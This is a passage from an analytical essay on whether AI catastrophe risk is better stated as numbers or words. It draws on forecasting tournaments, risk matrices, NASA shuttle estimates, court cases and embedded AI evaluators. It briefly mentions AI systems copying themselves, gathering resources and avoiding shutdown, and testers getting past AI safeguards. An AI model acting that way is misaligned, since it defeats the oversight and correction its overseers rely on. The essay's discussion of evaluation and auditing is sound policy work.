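A decade later, seven teams assessed another ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project. Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues describe the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). The organisers gave every team the same list of accidents, so differences in the results could not come from teams imagining different ones. The teams' estimates of how often each accident would happen still differed greatly, partly because they took failure rates from different databases. The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents would be most serious.

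The exercises measured how closely the estimates agreed, since nobody knew the true frequencies. But if two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 30. A plant could pass or fail a numerical limit depending on which consultant its owner hired. Officials can narrow the differences by prescribing the data and the method, as Dutch authorities have done for chemical plants. The consultants would then share any error in the prescribed data, so their agreement would not show that they were right, but it would let officials compare plants.

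### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who forecast an AI catastrophe have nothing like the failure records that reactor and chemical engineers have for valves and pipes. The largest study of their forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two.

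Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
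| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. For 2030 it is 200 times as high.

Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid them for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, in which a reply to a written comment could take more than a week. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong in their lifetimes. The participants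 most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

The experts may also have been an unusual group. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the most interested in such risks.

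The tournament could not score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against events, so it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The experts who did this best gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, far below the 3 percent that AI experts as a whole gave. This is weak evidence that the lower figure is more accurate. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

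Another problem is that answers can depend on how the question is worded. In the survey of the public that titotal cites, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI also fell, from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested them. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the experts' answer by a factor of 600.

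### What the scored questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were already known. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
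| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but the four outcomes are closely related, so they are closer to one surprise than four. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate because they were more optimistic. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

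Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but still did not beat the assumption that trends would continue. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and they would not predict the first disaster of its kind.

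The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most and least accurate participants held similar views about existential risk. The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI also explains only part of their disagreement with the experts. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In the survey, they gave 1 percent on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The corresponding figures for experts were 2 percent and 6 percent, so the experts' figure was still six times as high under the same assumption.

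### The sceptics and the concerned

The institute then tried to find out what caused the disagreement. For eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics began with a median of 0.10 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the concerned group with 25 percent, which is the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites. The medians ended at 0.12 and 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures, three credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI, not their opponents' arguments.

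The gap shows that people may still disagree after study and discussion. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and members of each group could summarise the other side's case well. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap is not a measure of how far apart experts usually are.

Participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe might not settle the argument. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the concerned group gave it 80 percent, so it would favour the sceptics by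 only about 1.25 to 1.

Averaging does not help much either. The ordinary average of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining figures this far apart, is about 1.5 percent. An official who wanted a single expert estimate would have to choose between the two without evidence about which is better.

But because both groups gave numbers instead of saying only that a catastrophe was "possible", it was clear that they disagreed mostly about timing. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their probabilities for a very bad outcome within 1,000 years were also fairly close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. However, the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping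 the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

Readers disagree about what verbal descriptions of risk mean, even when they have an official definition, which is a problem for a regulator that wants companies to describe such risks in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probability sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Readers typically gave figures much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and many did so even with the definitions available. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries.

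US intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as a 5 to 20 percent chance. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the agencies' scale on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). Without the definitions, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time. Letting readers open a table of definitions helped little. Printing the range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match rate to 66 percent.

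Adam Harris and Adam Corner, in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), found that people assigned a higher probability to the same probability phrase when the outcome was worse. A company that calls both a fraud and a pandemic "unlikely" may therefore convey two different probabilities without meaning to.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many companies combine verbal ratings of probability and severity in a risk matrix, like the one that railways use. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these matrices can give a smaller risk a worse rating than a larger one. Suppose a regulator calls a probability of 10 percent or more "likely", one of 1 to 10 percent "unlikely", and an accident that kills 100 to 1,000 people "major". The regulator colours "likely and major" red and "unlikely and major" amber. A 10 percent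 chance of killing 100 people is then red, although it carries 10 expected deaths, while a 9 percent chance of killing 900 people is amber and carries 81.

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 110 | Likely and major: red | 12 |
| B | 9% | 900 | Unlikely and major: amber | 81 |

Hazard A gets the worse rating, although hazard B is expected to cause nearly seven times as many deaths. Someone who gives extra weight to large disasters would consider the reversal even worse.

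Wherever the regulator draws the boundary, a hazard just above it with the mildest harm in its band will get a worse colour than one just below it with the gravest harm in the same band. Narrower bands reduce this error but cannot remove it. Cox found rules for colouring a grid so that every red risk is greater than every green one, but he calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

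Ratings are least accurate when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. In one of Cox's examples, probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard rates "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. Suppose every hazard's probability and damage add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 rates medium, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. One with a probability of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 rates low, but its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. In this case every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so an official would do better choosing between them at random than using the ratings.

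Frontier AI partly fits this pattern, since fraud is common but does limited harm, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormously harmful. The EU's code of practice allows companies to report risks in such a grid. Putting percentages on the axes would make the bands clear but would not remove the reversals. If a company has figures precise enough to place a hazard in the grid, it can report those figures as well.

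### What forecasters lose by rounding into words

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when words replace numerical probabilities. They used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters typically estimated the probability that a leader would lose office or a war would break out by a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into verbal categories, including the seven that intelligence agencies use, replaced each forecast with a single figure for its category, and scored both versions against what happened.

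Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Accuracy fell most with the coarsest categories, and it fell more for the best forecasters than for others because their fine distinctions were often right. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or very short deadlines.

The Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, shows why. Suppose that events of some kind happen 22 percent of the time. A forecaster who says "unlikely" gives them the agencies' range of 20 to 45 percent, with a midpoint of 32.5 percent. The average penalty for the rounding is

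(0.325 − 0.22)² ≈ 0.011

per question. This is small for any one forecast, but a forecaster can avoid it at no cost by giving the number.

We cannot learn from the study whether people can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. The agencies' lowest category is 1 to 5 percent. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the forecaster says 3 percent, the forecast is 300 times too high, but the average penalty is only about 0.0009. Most reactor and aircraft safety targets are far below the lowest category, and the agencies' scale has no term that an AI company could use for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

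### Short-term questions and unprecedented catastrophes

The evidence favours numerical forecasts for questions that events will settle within a few years. People can score and combine these forecasts and learn who makes better ones, and rounding the numbers into words loses information. Many important questions about AI are of this kind, such as how many ransomware attacks will succeed next year or when a model will pass a certain test. Forecasters may still be badly wrong, as they were about the Mathematical Olympiad, but people can measure the error if the forecasts are numerical.

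Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, for catastrophes without precedent, no track record shows whose figures to trust. A stated probability of 0.1 percent or 20 percent summarizes someone's opinion and could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Putting that opinion into words does not make it better informed. None of these studies shows that experts who say "very unlikely" judge unprecedented disasters more accurately than experts who say "0.1 percent". Readers of verbal ratings also cannot tell how far apart two experts' estimates are.

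## Whether numbers make companies and regulators more accountable

Even an inaccurate estimate could be worth publishing if the company then has to defend its reasoning. But the company could also use the figure to make a dangerous decision look scientific. NASA, the US space agency, has experience of both. It largely stopped calculating the risk of crewed flights in the 1960s, quoted far too optimistic figures in the 1980s, and took up serious risk assessment only after a fatal accident. NASA also judged the safety of its own flights, so its history is relevant to regulators as well as companies.

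### Why NASA gave up on numbers during Apollo

Early in the Apollo programme, analysts calculated the chance that astronauts would reach the moon and return. NASA later called the results "disappointingly low (and suspect)" in its guide to risk assessment. One estimate put the chance of success below 5 percent (Jones, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that the analysts had used deliberately pessimistic figures for each subsystem instead of their best estimates.

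Pessimism of this kind multiplies. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 essential subsystems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing. The mission succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If every analyst plays safe and says 3 percent, the calculated chance of success is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

In the event, Apollo crews landed on the moon in six of seven attempts.

Jones, an engineer at NASA, says the agency stopped doing risk analysis because it feared publicity. He quotes a later account in which NASA's administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Levine's *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*, a paper from the time, gives an engineering reason. It describes a policy of relying as little as possible on reliability figures "alone". Designers still made numerical predictions, but they had to ensure that no single failure would kill the crew, however improbable that failure was.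 Both explanations may be true, since officials had good reason to distrust the estimates and an obvious reason to keep them from the public. But they could have corrected the method instead of abandoning it for two decades.

NASA relied more on written arguments. Before the first Apollo spacewalk, safety staff listed ten grave hazards, wrote a long justification for each, and judged them all improbable (Rice, 1975, *Apollo Experience Report*). None of the ten occurred, but that is weak evidence that the ratings were right. Even if each hazard had a 1 in 20 chance of occurring, the crew would have avoided all ten about 60 percent of the time.

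### How managers arrived at 1 in 100,000

NASA needed a risk estimate for the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981, because a later flight was to carry Galileo, a spacecraft with plutonium on board. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were an obvious danger, and similar rockets had a long flight record. The physicist Richard Feynman reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. With mature designs and special care, a rate slightly below 1 in 100 seemed possible, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not.

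According to Jones, NASA replaced a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected to this "arbitrary assignment of risk levels". Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that NASA told analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis.

In January 1986 a booster seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board. Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

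The engineers disagreed about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the company that made the engines estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000.

NASA argued in a 1985 document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. He suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

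### What changed after Challenger

The commission called for an independent audit of NASA's risk assessments, and a National Research Council committee carried it out over 14 months. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the committee found that earlier estimates had rested almost entirely on subjective judgement, even though NASA had relevant test data. NASA then paid for trial studies of two shuttle systems, which identified important ways the systems could fail that its qualitative reviews had missed. In 1995 consultants completed the first assessment of a whole mission and put the chance of losing the shuttle between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230.

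NASA's official estimates of the risk fell as flights succeeded. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA put the risk at 1 in 50 in 1988 and about 1 in 250 in 1998, before new studies raised it to 1 in 123. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. Two of the shuttles' 135 flights ended in disaster. The table compares that record with the estimates, treating the risk as constant.

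| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers before Challenger) | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 250 (NASA in 1998) | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 in 123 (NASA before Columbia) | 1.1 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers before Challenger) | 1.4 | 39% |

The record almost rules out the managers' figure, but it cannot show which of the other three was best. The risk also fell over time as NASA fixed problems. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk from the first launch onwards. NPR reported in 2011 that they put it at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. So even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability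 Based on Historical Flight Data*, write that new rockets in general have failed more often than predicted because risk assessments usually describe a vehicle after years of use have exposed its early faults.

NASA is still reluctant to publish some figures. In March 2026, before the Artemis II flight around the moon, an official said the agency was "being really careful" not to give probabilities because it had so little data, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. For the later landings, NASA does have numerical thresholds of a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

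### What each side can claim from the shuttle

Supporters of numerical estimates can point out that the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 let Feynman expose their overconfidence, because he could compare it with the record of earlier rockets and with the engineers' estimates. If the managers had said only that the shuttle was "very safe", the engineers might have used the same words, and nobody would have noticed that their estimates differed a thousandfold. Once NASA adopted a proper method, even its most optimistic estimate was within a factor of four of the eventual loss rate, while the managers' figure had been about 1,500 times too low.

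Opponents can reply that the figure was exposed only after seven people had died, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Until then, managers could use it to defend their decisions. Feynman thought its most serious effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner.

Better estimates did not prevent the second shuttle accident either. In the early 1990s a study attributed about 10 percent of the shuttle's risk to the heat-resistant tiles on its underside. It found that insulation falling from the external fuel tank could damage them, and that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon repeated this warning in 2001. NASA kept flying the shuttle with this information, and in 2003 insulation from the tank broke open the front edge of Columbia's wing, another part of the heat shield.

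The Challenger case favours disclosing the disagreement and the evidence along with the figure. If NASA had been required to publish its engineers' estimates beside its managers', Congress and the astronauts could have asked about the gap before Challenger flew. Managers might have responded by discouraging engineers from making estimates, so a disclosure requirement would also need to protect engineers who make them.

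### Porter's explanation of why officials adopt numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argues that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". From 1936, for example, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to show that the benefits of each of its flood control projects exceeded the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its calculations, and the Corps responded by making them more uniform and explicit. French state engineers also made calculations, but their position was more secure and they could rely more on their own discretion.

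NASA partly fits this account. Apollo had strong support in Congress, as Jones notes, so its leaders could drop an unwelcome calculation. The shuttle was often at risk of cancellation, and its managers quoted a reassuring number. But Porter thinks figures convince outsiders because rules limit the discretion of whoever calculates them, and the shuttle managers' number was not bound by such rules. NASA accepted them only after the Challenger disaster had destroyed public trust.

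A new AI regulator would be in a weak position too. It would have no reputation and fewer specialists than the companies it supervised, and some critics would think it too strict while others thought it too lenient. If Porter is right, its officials will want a numerical limit whether or not the evidence can support one. Such a limit would help them resist lobbying, because a company over a published limit could not easily ask for a favour. It would also let them avoid responsibility after a disaster by pointing to an estimate that had been below the limit. To prevent this, the law could require officials to explain in writing why they accepted a risk, even when the estimate was below the limit.

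### How to get an estimate under a limit

A company can greatly lower a risk estimate without stating anything false. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 5,000, and a company asks four experts to estimate that chance. They answer 1 in 100, 1 in 500, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. The table shows how four choices, applied cumulatively, change the estimate.

| Choice | Estimate |
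|---|---|
| Ordinary average of all four experts | 1 in 317 |
| Use the geometric mean instead | 1 in 1,000 |
| Leave out the most worried expert | 1 in 2,200 |
| Leave out attacks that use a stolen copy of the model, assumed to be half the risk | 1 in 4,300 |
| Assume that a planned safeguard will stop half of the remaining attacks | 1 in 8,600 |

The estimate falls by a factor of 27, and the company passes. The company could defend every step, because many forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the expert may have misunderstood a question, any theft would be a crime committed by someone else, and the safeguard may well work.

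Officials can disagree about such choices in good faith. NASA required the capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station to have a risk of losing the crew no greater than 1 in 270. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that different parts of NASA calculated this figure in different ways, so the risk NASA was accepting depended on which office presented the result. The offices differed over which model of orbital debris to use and whether to count precautions taken during flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*.

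SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose* reports that NASA's safety advisers warned against treating the results as an absolute measure of risk. William Gerstenmaier, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, likewise thought the figures were suitable for comparing designs but not for stating the absolute risk. In a speech reported by The Space Review, he complained that policymakers wanted things simple, but admitted that he had no better method.

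A regulator could remove much of this freedom by setting the list of scenarios, the boundaries and the method of averaging before a company begins, and by choosing the experts itself. The company could still influence the experts, because it would supply most of the information about its model.

### What experts expect companies to do

Many specialists expect this kind of behaviour. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

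| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds can stop being good measures once they become targets | 1.20 |
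| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically prevent release | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted companies to use risk estimates, expected some companies to distort them, and did not favour an automatic ban based on them. They preferred having accredited outsiders (1.28) rather than the companies themselves (0.79) check whether a model exceeds a threshold. Those from the private sector were less keen than others (0.5 against 1.33) on having companies notify a public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold.

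These answers are opinions, not evidence of what companies have done. Schuett and colleagues collected them in autumn 2024, before most of the current rules existed, and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

### Whether words are harder to bend

Engineers and managers can bend verbal standards just as easily. Feynman describes how NASA set the working life of turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the permitted time, and a cracked blade counted as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack at that point. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

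NASA did much the same with the booster seals. They were not supposed to erode, but on one flight hot gas eroded one a third of the way through its radius. Because an experiment had shown that a seal would hold until cut three times as deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which means the design has failed even though the beam has not broken. Boeing's grading of the 737 MAX hazard as less than catastrophic also depended on the meaning of a word.

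The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people who accepted the damaged seals mostly believed, correctly, that they were following the rules. She called this process the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, punishing dishonesty would not be enough to prevent such mistakes under either a qualitative or a numerical standard.

Readers trust a distorted number more than a distorted description, but the number is easier to expose if the company has published its calculation. A critic can then change one assumption and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a word like "improbable".

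### How courts review words and numbers

American judges have often asked for numbers even when the law contained only words. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia. The leading opinion held that the agency first had to show a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, according to the opinion, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The justices left the agency to decide where a risk became significant between those two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

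A regulator that chooses a verbal standard to avoid arguments about numbers may face the same arguments in court. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products because it judged that they posed an "unreasonable risk", but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The judges faulted the agency for not properly considering less burdensome measures. They also calculated from its figures that parts of the ban would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life saved, and did not believe that Congress would have thought this reasonable. In 2016 Congress told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

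Judges are usually cautious about second-guessing a technical estimate. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let the US nuclear regulator assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The justices stressed that the regulator had disclosed the uncertainty and held that courts should be at their "most deferential" towards predictions at the frontiers of science. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though Congress can still give an agency discretion through words such as "reasonable".

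An AI regulator would therefore be vulnerable to different legal challenges under each kind of law. If the statute banned models with an "unreasonable risk", a company could ask the judge to decide what the phrase meant. If it limited the risk to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to challenge the regulator's estimate, and judges might defer to the regulator if it had explained its method. That deference would protect a careful estimate, but it could also protect a poor one that few judges could assess.

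### What makes a figure checkable

Feynman's own estimate for the shuttle's main engines shows what an outsider needs. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that at least one more unknown problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the risk from unknown problems was at least

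1 / (250,000 / 500) = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

The guess of one further problem is a judgement, but readers can see where it enters the calculation and replace it with their own. They could not do this with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

Independent reviewers also need the authority to require a response to their objections. The Air Force saw what was wrong with the booster figures, but NASA could ignore the objection. The committee that audited NASA after Challenger reported directly to the agency's administrator. An AI law could go further by making companies publish reviewers' objections and their own replies.

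The last requirement is to compare the estimate with events, which can be done before a catastrophe happens. Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely, a record compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 8 per flight. But there had been near misses, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Stan Kaplan showing that analyzing them could have revealed a much higher risk than NASA admitted. An AI company could likewise publish estimates for the separate steps leading to a disaster. Suppose it claims that its safeguards fail in 1 percent of attempts, and independent testers then get past them in 5 of 100. If the claim were true, testers would succeed 5 or more times in only about 1 in 300 such tests, so the company would have to revise its estimate.

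### What embedded evaluators could audit

Outside evaluators recently gained much better access to two leading AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

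OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

People with this access could audit parts of a risk estimate. Depending on the scope, they could repeat the capability tests, attack the safeguards and check whether the company had left out unfavourable results. They might also learn that its researchers privately thought the risk was much higher, as Feynman did by talking to NASA's engineers. They could not find out how many terrorists want a biological weapon. For loss of control, they could test particular claims about a model's behaviour but could not confirm an overall probability.

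They also have no overall figure to audit, and they cannot easily show that a description such as "very low" is wrong.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners can legally demand records and order changes, but the METR staff have access only by agreement, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to renew it. A regulator that wanted to rely on their audits would need to guarantee their access by law and decide what must happen when they reject a company's estimate.
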